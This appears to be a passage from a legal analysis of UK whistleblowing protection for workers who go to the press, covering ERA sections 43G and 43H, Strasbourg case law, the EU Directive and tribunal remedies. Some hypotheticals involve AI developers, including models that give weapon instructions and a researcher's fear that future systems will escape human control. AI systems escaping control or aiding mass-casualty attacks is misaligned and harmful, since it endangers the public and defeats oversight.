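The Act does not define "exceptionally serious". The best evidence of what Parliament meant is a short House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 05 June 1998 vol 590 cc611-39* (1998). Lord McCarthy proposed protecting a worker who "believes on reasonable grounds that the relevant failure is of a very serious nature". He thought it almost impossible for a worker to know in advance what was exceptional, and asked whether they would have to work out if only 4 or 8 per cent of illegalities were of that kind.

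Lord Haskel, for the government, said the section should apply "only in very rare cases", and to failures "objectively judged to be exceptionally serious". If a disclosure was "very serious, but hardly exceptional", the worker would have to rely on another section. He accepted that workers might find this difficult to judge, and hoped official guidance would show "what is exceptional and what is rare". Lord McCarthy withdrew his amendment without a vote.

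A tribunal may use a clear ministerial statement to help interpret ambiguous legislation, and Lord Haskel's is fairly clear. The wording of the Act also supports him, because section 43H refers to what the worker "reasonably believes" about the truth of the disclosure but not about the seriousness of the failure. A worker who sincerely and understandably thinks a failure is exceptionally serious will therefore probably lose if the tribunal disagrees.

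The outcome is less clear when the worker is mistaken about the facts. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer reads test results that appear to show a chatbot giving users working instructions for making nerve gas. She has good reason to trust the file and tells a newspaper. It later emerges that someone had mislabelled the file and the results came from a chemistry textbook.

Her employer could argue that section 43H requires a real failure. The Act says the failure "is" exceptionally serious, and here there was no failure. On this reading, a worker who skips the earlier steps takes the risk of being wrong.

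The engineer could answer that the tribunal should take the facts as she reasonably believed them to be and decide for itself how serious they would have been. The Act defines "the relevant failure" by reference to section 43B, which protects disclosures of what the worker reasonably believes the information tends to show. In *Babula*, a disclosure qualified although the offence the worker had in mind did not exist. If section 43H covered only real failures, its separate requirement of a reasonable belief in substantial truth would also have little point.

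The engineer's reading seems better, since it gives every part of the section an effect and still leaves the tribunal to judge seriousness. Elias's view that a false allegation can be reasonable to make also supports it, although he was discussing section 43G. Lord Haskel's words do not settle the point, because a tribunal can objectively judge how serious a failure is whether it is real or imagined. No appeal decision appears to have resolved the question.

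### The warden who leaked a report on poisoned land

Few decided cases help with the phrase. *Collins v National Trust* looks most like a section 43H case, but it is an employment tribunal ruling and binds no other tribunal. HoldtheFrontPage's *Gazette claims press freedom victory as whistle-blower is cleared over leak* reports that Peter Collins had been a warden for the National Trust, the conservation charity, for 18 years. His area included Trow Quarry, a beauty spot in South Shields on top of an eroding landfill site from the 1950s.

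South Tyneside Council had a report describing high levels of deadly poisons in the landfill, but took more than a year to pass it to the Trust, which owned the land. When Collins read it, he was horrified that his managers did not intend to close the area. He secretly gave the report to Murray Kelso, the crime reporter at the *Shields Gazette*. The Trust dismissed him for breaching its press protocol, and he lost his home, a cottage the Trust owned.

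The tribunal found that Collins was "genuinely worried about the public having access to the site" and that it was reasonable for him to go to the press. It held that the Trust had unfairly dismissed him. Press Gazette reported that a later hearing would decide his compensation and whether he would get his job back.

The newspaper coverage prompted the council to publish a second report, which downgraded the risks. A special commission of councillors then found that the site was safe and called the coverage over the top, though it also criticised the council for holding on to the original report for so long. These later findings did not defeat Collins's claim, so the ruling is at least consistent with judging a danger by how it reasonably appeared to the worker.

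However, it is weak evidence of what "exceptionally serious" means, because neither press report says whether the tribunal applied section 43G or section 43H. The passages they quote about his worry and the reasonableness of his disclosure would fit either section.

### The carer whose allegations nobody could confirm

A serious accusation does not make up for weak grounds. Thompsons' *Muchesa v Central and Cecil Housing Care Support* describes how Miss Muchesa, a senior night carer at a nursing home for people with dementia, made very serious allegations about standards there to a resident's daughter in May 2005. The daughter told a GP, who visited and found no signs of neglect. Muchesa also rang the police and social services. After her employer suspended her, she complained to the care inspectorate. It had found no major concerns on an unannounced visit a week before the suspension, and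 when it inspected again it found no basis for her complaints.

The employment tribunal held that she had not acted in good faith, as the law then required, and did not reasonably believe what she had said. The EAT upheld that decision in August 2008. It said the tribunal could consider whether the complaints were true when deciding what she reasonably believed. Their truth mattered more than usual because she claimed to have seen the events herself, and it is harder to be reasonably mistaken about what you saw than about what a colleague told you.

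According to the headnote of *Muchesa v Central and Cecil Housing Care Support* (2008), Muchesa's dismissal was still unfair because of the procedure her employer had used. But a proper procedure would have led to a fair dismissal for misconduct, and she was entitled only to a basic award.

Thompsons describes the appeal as a decision on section 43G, so it is not authority on exceptional seriousness. But section 43H has the same test of substantial truth, and employment tribunals would have to follow the EAT's approach to that test. In *Korashi*, the tribunal considered a doctor's police complaint under both sections, and the doctor likewise needed reasonable grounds for linking a colleague to four deaths.

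Few cases depend on section 43H, probably because most people who go to the press have already complained to someone or fear retaliation, so they can use section 43G and avoid arguing about the word "exceptionally". Those who are unsure can rely on both sections, as Stewart did. There is no binding decision on how serious a failure must be, so the following examples rest on the wording of section 43H, the 1998 debate and comparisons with section 43G cases.

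### A small chance of mass death

An engineer estimates a one in 1,000 chance that her company's new AI model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The company will publish the model next week for anyone to download. On her figures, the release would kill 1,000 people on average, although by far the most likely result is that it kills nobody.

She would emphasise severity. She would also point out that section 43B covers people whose health or safety is "likely to be endangered", and that people can be in danger without being likely to die. For example, a nuclear reactor with a one in 1,000 chance of exploding next week is dangerous. As for timing, the company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

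The employer would reply that almost any lapse carries some tiny chance of disaster; a tired lorry driver, for example, might hit a school bus. If the worst imaginable result were enough, section 43H would cover far more than Lord Haskel's "very rare cases". The employer would add that someone must still obtain the materials and make them work, which leaves time to tell a regulator.

The engineer's case would depend largely on where the one-in-1,000 figure came from. She would have a strong argument if people with no training had followed the model's instructions successfully in a controlled trial. If she had made the figure up, she would struggle to show even that she reasonably believed it. She would be safer giving the journalist the trial results and leaving out the claim about a million deaths.

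The type of failure she relies on also matters. If she says only that the company broke a legal duty to run a test, the relevant failure is a missed test, which may not sound exceptional. If she relies instead on the danger to health and safety, that danger is the relevant failure.

### A certain but limited harm

A carer might discover that a manager is withholding prescribed painkillers from one resident with dementia, who spends every night in agony. Because the harm is already happening, nobody could dispute its likelihood or imminence, and the argument would be about its severity.

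The employer would say that this is dreadful but is what Lord Haskel meant by "very serious, but hardly exceptional". The carer would answer that Parliament did not set a minimum number of victims. She could cite *Chesterton*, where the Court of Appeal considered how badly people suffered and whether the wrongdoing was deliberate. That decision was about the public interest, but the same factors seem relevant here. Deliberate cruelty to someone who cannot complain is arguably exceptional, though a tribunal could reasonably decide either way.

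A company that overcharges 100,000 customers by £5 each takes £500,000, but nobody suffers much. A worker who told a newspaper about it would probably fail under section 43H. Both workers could avoid the question of whether the failure is serious enough by emailing a senior manager first, since they could then rely on section 43G. The carer would also be wise to ring the care regulator, which might get the resident her medicine sooner than a journalist could.

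### A danger years away

A site engineer learns that his company has buried drums of toxic waste beside a reservoir. He calculates that they will rust through in about 15 years and poison a town's water. The poisoning would be severe and, if he is right, likely. The employer would argue that, with 15 years to go, he could have spent a month trying the environmental regulator first. It could cite *Bright*, where the tribunal found "no urgency" because no patient had reacted badly to the nun's habit.

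The engineer could point out that section 43H does not mention urgency. Poisoning a town is just as serious if it happens in 15 years as if it happens tomorrow. The delay should therefore matter mainly to whether going public was reasonable, where the employer has the better argument. That argument would be weaker if contractors were about to pour concrete over the drums on Monday, because the easiest chance to prevent the harm would be gone in days, even though the harm itself was still 15 years away.

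Long-range fears about AI are harder to fit into section 43H. A researcher may believe that the systems her company builds in ten years will escape human control. She would need information tending to show that people are likely to be endangered, and her opinion about models that don't exist yet may not be enough. Her case would be stronger if she had documents showing that the company already knew its control methods were failing and planned to carry on anyway.

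### A failure already fixed

Suppose thieves copy an AI model that can help people make biological weapons. The developer closes the security hole the same day but tells nobody. An employee learns of the theft six months later and goes to a newspaper.

The employer would say that the failure is over and unlikely to happen again. It might add that section 43H uses the present tense, requiring a failure that "is" exceptionally serious. That argument is weak, because section 43B expressly covers past failures, and "is of an exceptionally serious nature" more naturally describes the kind of failure than its timing. The employee would also say that the danger continues because the company has fixed the security hole but the thieves still have the model, and that deliberate concealment is a separate relevant failure.

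Her case would be much weaker if the company had discovered the hole before anyone used it. She might still persuade a tribunal that leaving such a model unprotected was exceptionally serious. But with no stolen copy to warn people about, she would have to explain why she needed to go to a newspaper before raising her concerns with the company or a regulator.

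## Does the right to free expression widen the protection?

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of expression, including the right to pass on information. A state may restrict it only where doing so is "necessary in a democratic society". The Convention is not an EU treaty, so Brexit did not end its effect in the UK.

A worker at a private company cannot sue the company for breaching Article 10, because the Human Rights Act 1998 gives claims only against public authorities. Article 10 still affects her employment tribunal claim indirectly. Section 3 of the Act requires courts and tribunals to read legislation, including Part IVA of the ERA, compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible, whoever the employer is.

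The main whistleblowing example is *Gilham*. Claire Gilham, a district judge, complained that spending cuts had left judges with too much work and without secure courtrooms, and she said that the handling of her complaints badly damaged her health. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), she was not a "worker" on an ordinary reading of the ERA because judges hold an office and have no contract. But excluding judges from the protection discriminated against them in their right to free expression, and nobody had offered a legitimate reason for it. The court therefore read "worker" to include judges, which it said did not "go against the grain" of the ERA.

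*Gilham* binds every tribunal, but it concerned who may bring a claim, not what a worker must show before going to the press. Milsom, who had acted for Protect, the whistleblowing charity that intervened in support of the judge, wrote in *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* that the decision had opened a "new frontier" for the Convention in employment disputes. The courts have not extended the protection much further. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused to extend it to someone who had only applied for a job.

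If a tribunal cannot find a compatible reading under section 3, it must apply the ERA as it stands. Only the higher courts can declare legislation incompatible with the Convention, and a declaration does not change the result for the worker who obtained it.

### The press officer, the nurse and the tax returns

The European Court of Human Rights set out its test for whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In January 2003 he gave a newspaper two letters that the office had received. In one, the deputy speaker of parliament asked the Prosecutor General to get personally involved in a case against four police officers accused of ill-treating detainees. The office dismissed Guja, and the Moldovan courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court held unanimously that this violated Article 10 and awarded him €10,000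 plus costs.

The court considered six matters:

- whether the worker had another effective channel
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the harm to the employer
- the worker's motive
- how severe the punishment was

It applied them in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) to Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse at a Berlin nursing home run by a company majority-owned by the state of Berlin. Between January 2003 and October 2004, she and her colleagues repeatedly told managers that they were short of staff and that nobody was documenting care properly. Inspectors also noted serious shortcomings. She then made a criminal complaint against the company, which dismissed her without notice. The court again found a violation. It thought the information vitally important because the residents were vulnerable, and counted it in her favour that she had not gone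 straight to the media. It accepted that the complaint had harmed the company's reputation, but considered that dismissal without notice was the heaviest penalty in employment law and could frighten other staff into silence.

The leading decision on a private employer is the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC. Another employee had already leaked documents about favourable tax deals between Luxembourg and multinational companies, and a television programme had used them. In 2012 Halet gave the programme's journalist 14 tax returns and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him, and a court fined him €1,000.

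Luxembourg's Court of Appeal had decided that Halet failed only one of the six criteria. It held that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest because the tax returns revealed nothing "essential, new and previously unknown". The Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's most senior formation, disagreed by 12 votes to 5. It said that public debates are not "frozen in time", and that ordinary taxpayers could understand a famous company's tax return much more easily than a complex tax ruling. It also accepted that Halet could go directly to the media, because the tax arrangements were lawful and were PwC's normal business, so complaining to a manager would have achieved nothing.

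### How the six criteria compare with section 43G

The table compares the Strasbourg criteria with the conditions in section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* and with the section 43B test that every disclosure must pass.

| Criterion | Strasbourg | ERA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other channels | Internal reporting comes first, unless it would not work, would bring retaliation, or the concern is the employer's core business | The worker must meet one of three preconditions, and going public must be reasonable | The ERA is stricter, because a worker who meets no precondition loses under section 43G |
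| Public interest | The court weighs it for itself, and lawful but reprehensible conduct can count | The worker needs a reasonable belief in it, and the failure must be of a listed kind | The ERA is more generous about belief but stricter about subject matter |
| Authenticity | The worker must check the information as far as circumstances allow | The worker must reasonably believe that it is substantially true | Close match |
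| Harm | All harm counts, including harm to clients and to the public | The listed factor is confidentiality owed to others, though all the circumstances count | The ERA is slightly more generous, since it does not list harm to the employer |
| Motive | A grudge or hope of gain weakens the claim | Acting for personal gain defeats the claim, but a grudge does not | The ERA is more generous about grudges and stricter about gain |
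| Punishment | A lighter penalty is easier to justify | It makes no difference to whether the disclosure is protected | The ERA is more generous |

The Strasbourg court looks at the six criteria together, so a strong point can make up for a weak one, whereas a worker relying on section 43G has to pass every test.

The two systems can produce very similar results when they assess the authenticity of a disclosure. The European Court of Human Rights' *Whistle-blowing* (2026) summarises *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), in which a doctor accused a colleague of killing patients. The court found no violation because the doctor, though acting in good faith, had not checked the facts as well as he could have. Dr Korashi's complaint to the police had much the same problem.

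Someone who sells a story is likely to lose under both the ERA and the right to free expression. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a prison officer had taken money from a journalist for information about his prison. The Strasbourg court did not treat him as a whistleblower, because the public interest was not his only concern. A worker who speaks out of spite but asks for nothing in return has a better chance under the ERA than under the right to free expression.

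Halet would probably have failed at the first step in a British tribunal. The tax arrangements broke no law, and section 43B does not list "reprehensible" conduct. The Luxembourg courts had also convicted him of breaching professional secrecy, and a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime. The Strasbourg court instead treated the breach as one harm to weigh against the public interest.

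This difference could matter to staff at an AI developer. Suppose an engineer learns that her company is quietly and lawfully lobbying against safety rules it praises in public. Article 10 might protect her if she told a newspaper, but she would struggle to name a relevant failure under the ERA. She would not have that difficulty if she learned instead that the company was about to release a model that endangered people.

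In *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024), a private chemical factory dismissed a senior researcher without notice after he disclosed sensitive information in a press interview. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his right to free expression, though by its own account it did not decide whether he was a whistleblower. The case still shows that a private employer's wish for secrecy does not automatically prevail.

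### What Article 10 could change in a British tribunal

Article 10 is most likely to help a worker show that going public was reasonable. The reasonableness test in section 43G covers "all the circumstances", so a tribunal can consider *Halet* without giving the section's words an unnatural meaning.

The most useful part of *Halet* may be the court's comments on old information. The surgeon in *Jesudason* lost partly because he told the media "little if anything new". The Court of Appeal decided his case three years before *Halet*, and a worker in his position could now argue that repeating known information may also serve the public interest. The worker would still need to show that the disclosure added something, as Halet's tax returns did. Jesudason would probably have lost anyway, since his employer was already acting on an outside review. Stewart's case is closer to *Halet* because she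 corroborated a disputed account.

Changing the preconditions would be much harder. To let workers go straight to the press about an employer's core business, a tribunal would have to add a fourth precondition to the list of three in section 43G, which looks more like rewriting the section than interpreting it. In practice, the worker can often avoid the problem by emailing her manager first, which meets precondition (c). An email would not help if the conduct is lawful and falls outside section 43B, and reading a new kind of failure into section 43B's list would be just as difficult.

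So far Article 10 has had little visible influence on the best-known British cases about going public. In *Jesudason*, Sir Patrick Elias based his "last resort" remark on the structure of the legislation. The passage that James and West quote from the *Stewart* ruling does not mention Article 10 when it explains why the BBC was a reasonable choice. Other tribunals may have relied on Article 10 in rulings that attracted less attention. A worker can raise the argument, but relying on it to go to a journalist would be risky unless she also met the ordinary wording of section 43G.

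### The EU's fixed triggers

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 does not bind the UK, which left the EU before the December 2021 deadline for member states to put it into national law. The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as data protection and product safety, and requires the worker to have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

Under Article 15, a worker who goes public is protected in any of these situations:

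- She reported to a public authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline. An authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably not solve the problem, for example because someone may destroy evidence or the authority is involved.

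If she meets one of these conditions, she does not also have to prove that going public was reasonable in all the circumstances.

Suppose two engineers, one in Dublin and one in London, tell their data protection regulators that their company has unlawfully trained a model on customers' messages. A year later, neither regulator has done anything. The Dublin engineer can go to a newspaper because the regulator's deadline has passed. The London engineer has met precondition (c), and the regulator's failure to act helps her case, but a tribunal could still decide that she chose the wrong newspaper or handed over too much information.

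The British rules are more generous if the engineers tell only their managers. Telling managers satisfies precondition (c), whereas the first situation in Article 15 requires a report to an authority.

### Is the British test too uncertain to rely on?

A worker has to decide whether to call a journalist long before a tribunal rules on whether the call was reasonable. Stewart's ruling came more than three years after her interview, and another panel could lawfully have decided against her on the same facts. Media Defence, which intervened in *Halet*, argued that any uncertainty about protection discourages people from speaking up.

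Even large employers can misjudge the law. Protect's *Can civil servants ever blow the whistle to the press?* reports that the Foreign Office could think of no situation in which its staff could properly go to a journalist. Protect pointed out that this contradicted the ERA, and Stewart's win supports this. The department got this wrong despite having its own lawyers, so an engineer deciding alone can hardly be confident of getting it right.

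Article 10 does not remove the uncertainty. Halet waited more than ten years after his disclosure for the final judgment. The Grand Chamber praised the Luxembourg appeal court for its diligence in applying the six criteria, then found that it had weighed them wrongly. Four of the dissenting judges complained that the majority had made the test even vaguer by protecting some information merely because it sparks public debate. They thought almost anything could fit that description, even a leader's health. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argued instead that the judgment still fell short for whistleblowers.

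One argument for a flexible test is that it can protect the people whom whistleblowers accuse. The doctor in *Gawlik* told prosecutors that a colleague was killing patients. If he had gone to a newspaper instead, the accusation could have ruined the colleague before anyone checked the files. A tribunal that considers all the circumstances can ask whether the worker needed to name anyone. It can also favour workers who tell someone who can fix the problem.

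The EU's rules also leave some uncertainty. A worker can easily check whether a deadline has passed, but may still have to argue about whether the authority's action was "appropriate" or whether a danger was "manifest".

The argument for flexibility is convincing when a worker accuses a named colleague, but much less so when a regulator has ignored a well-documented danger for a year. Parliament could keep the reasonableness test and still make the second case more predictable, for example by presuming that it is reasonable to go public once a regulator has missed a fixed deadline. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the worker had named people needlessly or published customers' private details.

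## What does protection give a worker who has gone public, and where does it stop?

A worker who meets the conditions in section 43G or 43H has the same rights as one who emailed a manager. She can seek compensation in an employment tribunal if her employer suspends or dismisses her for the disclosure, but these rights do not prevent the employer from doing so. To win, she also needs the tribunal to accept that the employer acted because of the disclosure. A claim can fail on that point even when both sides agree that the disclosure was protected.

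### Three claims with different rules

A whistleblower can claim for detriment or, if she is an employee who was dismissed, for automatic unfair dismissal. An employee can also claim ordinary unfair dismissal, which does not require a protected disclosure. The table draws partly on Kingsley Napley's *Employment Tribunal Whistleblowing Claims* (2026).

| | Detriment (section 47B) | Automatic unfair dismissal (section 103A) | Ordinary unfair dismissal (section 98) |
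|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any worker | Employees, from their first day | Employees with two years' service, or six months if the job ends on or after 1 January 2027 |
| Link to the disclosure | It materially influenced the treatment | It was the only or main reason for the dismissal | None needed |
| Who can be liable | The employer, and colleagues who took part | The employer | The employer |
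| Compensation | Financial loss and injury to feelings, with no fixed cap | Financial loss, with no cap | Financial loss, with a cap until the rules change on 1 January 2027 |
| Interim relief | No | Yes | No |

A claim for ordinary unfair dismissal is a useful fallback for someone whose press disclosure may fail the reasonableness test. It was the only dismissal claim that Josie Stewart won against the Foreign Office. The employer has to show a potentially fair reason for the dismissal, such as misconduct, and the tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing the person for that reason.

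The fallback, an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, is about to become more valuable. Peninsula's *Regulations made that will bring unfair dismissal changes into force* explains that the shorter qualifying period and the removal of the compensation cap apply whenever the job legally ends on or after 1 January 2027. This can include someone dismissed in late December without the minimum statutory notice. The cap was £118,223 in February 2026, according to Kingsley Napley, which expects fewer people to bring whistleblowing claims merely to get around the cap or the service requirement.

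### Compensation, interim relief and deadlines

If a detriment claim succeeds, the tribunal must declare that the employer broke the law and may award whatever compensation it considers just and equitable. An engineer whose company moved her to a worse job after a newspaper interview could recover the bonus she lost and compensation for her distress. If the company dismissed her, she could recover lost earnings, but not compensation for the distress of losing the job. A tribunal can also order an employer to take a dismissed employee back, and may award extra money if the employer refuses. The tribunal can reduce an award if the worker's conduct contributed to the detriment or dismissal.

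An employee who claims automatic unfair dismissal can ask for interim relief, which can keep her pay coming until the final hearing. She must apply within seven days of her job ending. The tribunal must think she is "likely" to win, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal has long interpreted as having a "pretty good chance", meaning more than 51 per cent. If the employer will not take her back in the meantime, the tribunal can order it to keep paying her, and she normally keeps the money even if she later loses.

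Interim relief is harder to get for a worker who has gone to the press. The judge usually decides on documents and brief arguments, and must think the employee is likely to succeed on every disputed point. An employee who told her manager may only have to deal with section 43B and the employer's reason for dismissing her, but one who told a newspaper must also deal with substantial truth, personal gain, the preconditions and reasonableness.

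The *Employment Rights Act 2025* has doubled the deadline for the main claims from three months to six if the detriment or dismissal happened on or after 1 October 2026. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026* (2026), the deadline for a series of acts runs from the last one, and early conciliation, the settlement attempt usually required before a claim, can now last 12 weeks.

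Some workers therefore have claims under both rules. If a company suspended an engineer on 20 September 2026 and dismissed her on 10 October, she has six months to claim for the dismissal. Her claim for the suspension has the old three-month limit, unless the suspension was part of a series of similar acts that continued into October. The seven-day limit for interim relief does not appear to have changed.

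### How strong must the link to the disclosure be?

Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* forbids detriment "on the ground that" the worker made a protected disclosure. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that this means the disclosure materially influenced the employer, with "materially" meaning more than trivially. Under section 48, the employer has to show why it acted.

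An employee's dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason for it. This test is stricter than the one for detriment, which Irwin Mitchell's *Can an employee allege their dismissal is a detriment for whistleblowing?* (2025) therefore describes as much easier to establish.

Suppose an AI developer closes a project and has to demote or dismiss one of two researchers. It picks the one who spoke to a newspaper, mainly because her results were weaker but partly because her managers resented the article. If it moves her to a worse job, she should win a detriment claim, because the resentment had a real influence on the decision. If it dismisses her, her automatic unfair dismissal claim should fail, because her results were the main reason. She could still claim ordinary unfair dismissal if she had worked there long enough.

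*Argence-Lafon*, the case of the underwriter who suspected fraud in an oil well claim, shows that whether a disclosure is protected, whether it led to the worker's treatment and whether a dismissal was fair are separate issues. The employment tribunal accepted that three of his disclosures were protected but held that they were not the ground for the two detriments he complained of, or the main reason for his dismissal. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld those findings but allowed his appeal on ordinary unfair dismissal, because the tribunal had judged the dismissal's fairness without analysing his internal appeal against it.

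An employer can be liable even if the person who dismisses theworker knows nothing about the disclosure. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to an employee's disclosure by making her look incompetent, and a second manager dismissed her in the honest belief that her work was poor. The Supreme Court held that if a manager above the employee hides the real reason for dismissing her behind an invented one, the tribunal must look at the real reason.

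The EAT applied that rule in a case reported in Employment Cases Update's *Henderson v GCRM Ltd & Ors [2025] EAT 136* (2025). Ann Henderson, an embryologist, argued that her manager had manipulated the person who dismissed her. The employment tribunal had rejected her claim for automatic unfair dismissal without making clear findings on that argument, so the EAT sent the claim back. The EAT also held that a manager who honestly believes a false reason is not personally liable.

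### The Supreme Court's ruling in Wicked Vision

Until December 2026, dismissed employees could avoid the main reason test by bringing a detriment claim instead. Section 47B(2) bars an employee's detriment claim if the detriment "amounts to dismissal", but in *Timis v Osipov* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that this only prevented a claim against the employer for its own act. An employee could still sue the colleagues who decided to dismiss him, and could hold the employer liable for what they did. Osipov's employer was insolvent, so the ruling let him recover compensation from two directors, who had insurance.

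Ian Rice, who was head of UK sales at Wicked Vision, tried to use the same route. The company dismissed him in February 2021 and gave redundancy as the reason. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court rules employees cannot bring whistleblowing detriment claims based on dismissal*, he alleged that the owner had really dismissed him for disclosing breaches of the government's pandemic furlough scheme. He wanted to add a claim that the dismissal was also a detriment. Gail Treadwell wanted to do the same in her case against Barton Turns Developments.

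The EAT gave conflicting answers in the two cases. The Court of Appeal then disagreed with *Osipov* but considered itself bound to follow it, so it allowed both employees to add the claim, as the UK Supreme Court's *Rice (Respondent) v Wicked Vision Limited (Appellant)* (2026) explains. The employers appealed.

On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the employers and overturned *Osipov*. Crane (2026), in *Richard Leiper KC acts for successful appellant in Wicked Vision v Rice*, reports that the court treated dismissal as always legally the employer's act. An employee can therefore challenge a dismissal only through an unfair dismissal claim against the employer. The court recognised that this makes the test of causation higher for dismissal than for other mistreatment, but attributed the difference to the two separate regimes Parliament had enacted.

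The ruling binds every employment tribunal. It is no longer enough for an employee who has gone public and lost her job to prove that the interview had some influence on the dismissal. The ruling also means she may recover little if her employer is a start-up that has run out of money. She can still bring detriment claims over earlier treatment, such as a suspension or a false accusation, including against the colleagues responsible.

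It is less certain whether she could claim her lost earnings through one of those earlier detriments. *Osipov* also allowed such a claim where a colleague's separate act led to the dismissal, in a passage quoted in Guildhall Chambers' *Rice v Wicked Vision [2025] EWCA Civ 1446* (2025). An employee could argue that this part of *Osipov* survives, since a dishonest report by a manager is not itself a dismissal. But the employer would reply that she was seeking compensation for a dismissal without meeting the test Parliament set for it.

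A contractor may now be better placed than an employee. Section 47B(2) excludes only employees, so a worker who is not an employee can still treat the end of her contract as a detriment and rely on the easier test. *49 Remedies* (2021), the section of the ERA on compensation for detriment, limits her award to what an employee could have received for automatic unfair dismissal.

### When the employer objects to how the worker behaved

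Employers often accept that a disclosure was protected but argue that they acted because of something else the worker did around the same time. *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) is the classic example. Evans, a technology teacher, thought the school's new computer network was insecure and that pupils could get at confidential information. He broke into it to prove his point and told the school what he had done. The school gave him a warning, and he resigned. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for breaking in. The ERA protects disclosures, but not misconduct committed to show that a concern is well founded.

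The claimant in *Panayiotou v Kernaghan* (2014) was a Hampshire police officer who had reported racism among colleagues and poor treatment of victims of crimes such as rape and domestic violence. He was dissatisfied with the response and campaigned for the action he wanted, which took up a great deal of managers' time. He was also off sick for long periods. The force eventually dismissed him over outside business interests. The employment tribunal found that the force had acted because of his long absence and the way he pursued his complaints, not because he had made disclosures. The EAT accepted this distinction, as long as the other reasons are "genuinely separable" from the disclosure and actually caused the employer to act.

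A dismissal for the way a worker raised a concern can fall outside whistleblowing protection even if the worker's conduct was not outrageous. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), a bank's head of financial audit had questioned a senior lawyer's professional knowledge while raising a concern about a contract. The bank dismissed her for the way she had treated the lawyer. The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's finding that this was the real reason, and held that such reasons are not limited to serious misconduct or wholly unreasonable behaviour.

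These decisions bind employment tribunals, but whether a reason is separable in a particular case is a question of fact. They are also open to abuse, because almost every whistleblower upsets somebody, and an employer that wants to punish a disclosure can usually find fault with its tone. Judges have acknowledged this and told tribunals to examine such explanations carefully.

Suppose an engineer meets every condition in section 43G, and her company says it dismissed her only for the manner of her disclosure, because she spoke to a journalist without permission. She has a good answer, because speaking to the journalist was the protected disclosure. If the company could treat the choice of recipient as only a matter of manner, section 43G would protect almost nobody. The company would have a stronger case if it dismissed her for lying to its investigators about whether she was the source,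 or for using a colleague's password to find the story. It might also rely on a breach of its information rules, much as OpenAI did when it dismissed three researchers, and a British tribunal would then have to decide whether that was the true reason.

### When an employer's false reply is lawful

A worker who publicly criticises an employer should expect it to reply publicly. The surgeon in *Jesudason* also brought a claim over letters that the chairman of Alder Hey's trust had sent to third parties. The letters wrongly stated that investigations had found nothing in his allegations, and accused him of "weakening genuine whistleblowing". The employment tribunal held that the letters were not a detriment, because the trust was only defending its position.

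The Court of Appeal disagreed. As Old Square Chambers reports, Sir Patrick Elias held that harmful remarks about a whistleblower are still a detriment even if the employer had a respectable motive. It was enough that Jesudason could reasonably regard the letters as damaging to his reputation and integrity. He had resigned before the chairman wrote them, which shows that a worker can complain about treatment that occurs after the job has ended.

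Jesudason still lost, because the employer's motive matters when a tribunal decides why it acted. Elias held that the tribunal was entitled to find that the trust wrote the letters to limit the damage from his partly misleading public claims. Jesudason had not been "in the direct line of fire". Ceri Fuller and Hilary Larter of the law firm DAC Beachcroft warned employers in a 2020 note, *Whistleblowing*, that the case depended on its facts and does not let them make whatever damaging comments they like.

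It is sensible in principle to distinguish answering a disclosure from punishing someone for it, since a hospital must be able to reassure patients. The distinction is harder to accept when the answer is untrue. The trust would have had no reason to write the letters if Jesudason had stayed silent, and it could have defended itself accurately. But liability under section 47B depends on the employer's reason for acting, and the section does not prohibit false statements as such.

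Another tribunal could reach a different result on a more personal attack. If a newspaper reports that an AI company skipped a safety test, the company can reply that it ran the test, and it will not necessarily be liable if that reply is mistaken. If the company instead tells reporters that the engineer has a history of mental illness, that does not answer her claim about the test, and a tribunal could easily infer that the company wanted to hurt her for speaking.

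### Taking documents is a separate question

*Bolton School* also matters when a worker wants to show a journalist proof. A tribunal may find that handing over a document was reasonable but that the employer acted because of how the worker got it. The confidentiality factor in section 43G(3) helps decide whether the disclosure was reasonable, but it does not excuse copying the document.

In *Brandeaux Advisers v Chadwick* (2010), a contract case with no claim under Part IVA, an employee had emailed large quantities of her employer's confidential documents to a private account, partly in case she needed them in a future dispute. The High Court held that this breach was serious enough to justify dismissing her. The decision does not settle how a tribunal should treat someone who copies a single page to support a protected disclosure, but employers can use it to argue that copying justifies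 dismissal.

A worker can argue that some copying is part of disclosing. She can't give a reporter a test report without first taking it or a copy of it, so dismissing her for that step looks much like dismissing her for the disclosure. This argument is strongest if she already had access to the report for her work and copied nothing else, and weak if she searched folders she had no legitimate reason to open or copied the model's code when the report was enough. She can often avoid the problem by telling the journalist what the document contains and where a regulator could find it.

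### Gagging clauses and disclosures that are crimes

Many workers have signed a promise to keep their employer's business secret. Section 43J, reproduced in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes such a promise void to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The section covers employment contracts and settlement agreements, including those in which the worker agrees to drop a claim. A departing engineer can therefore accept money to settle her dispute and still make a protected disclosure later.

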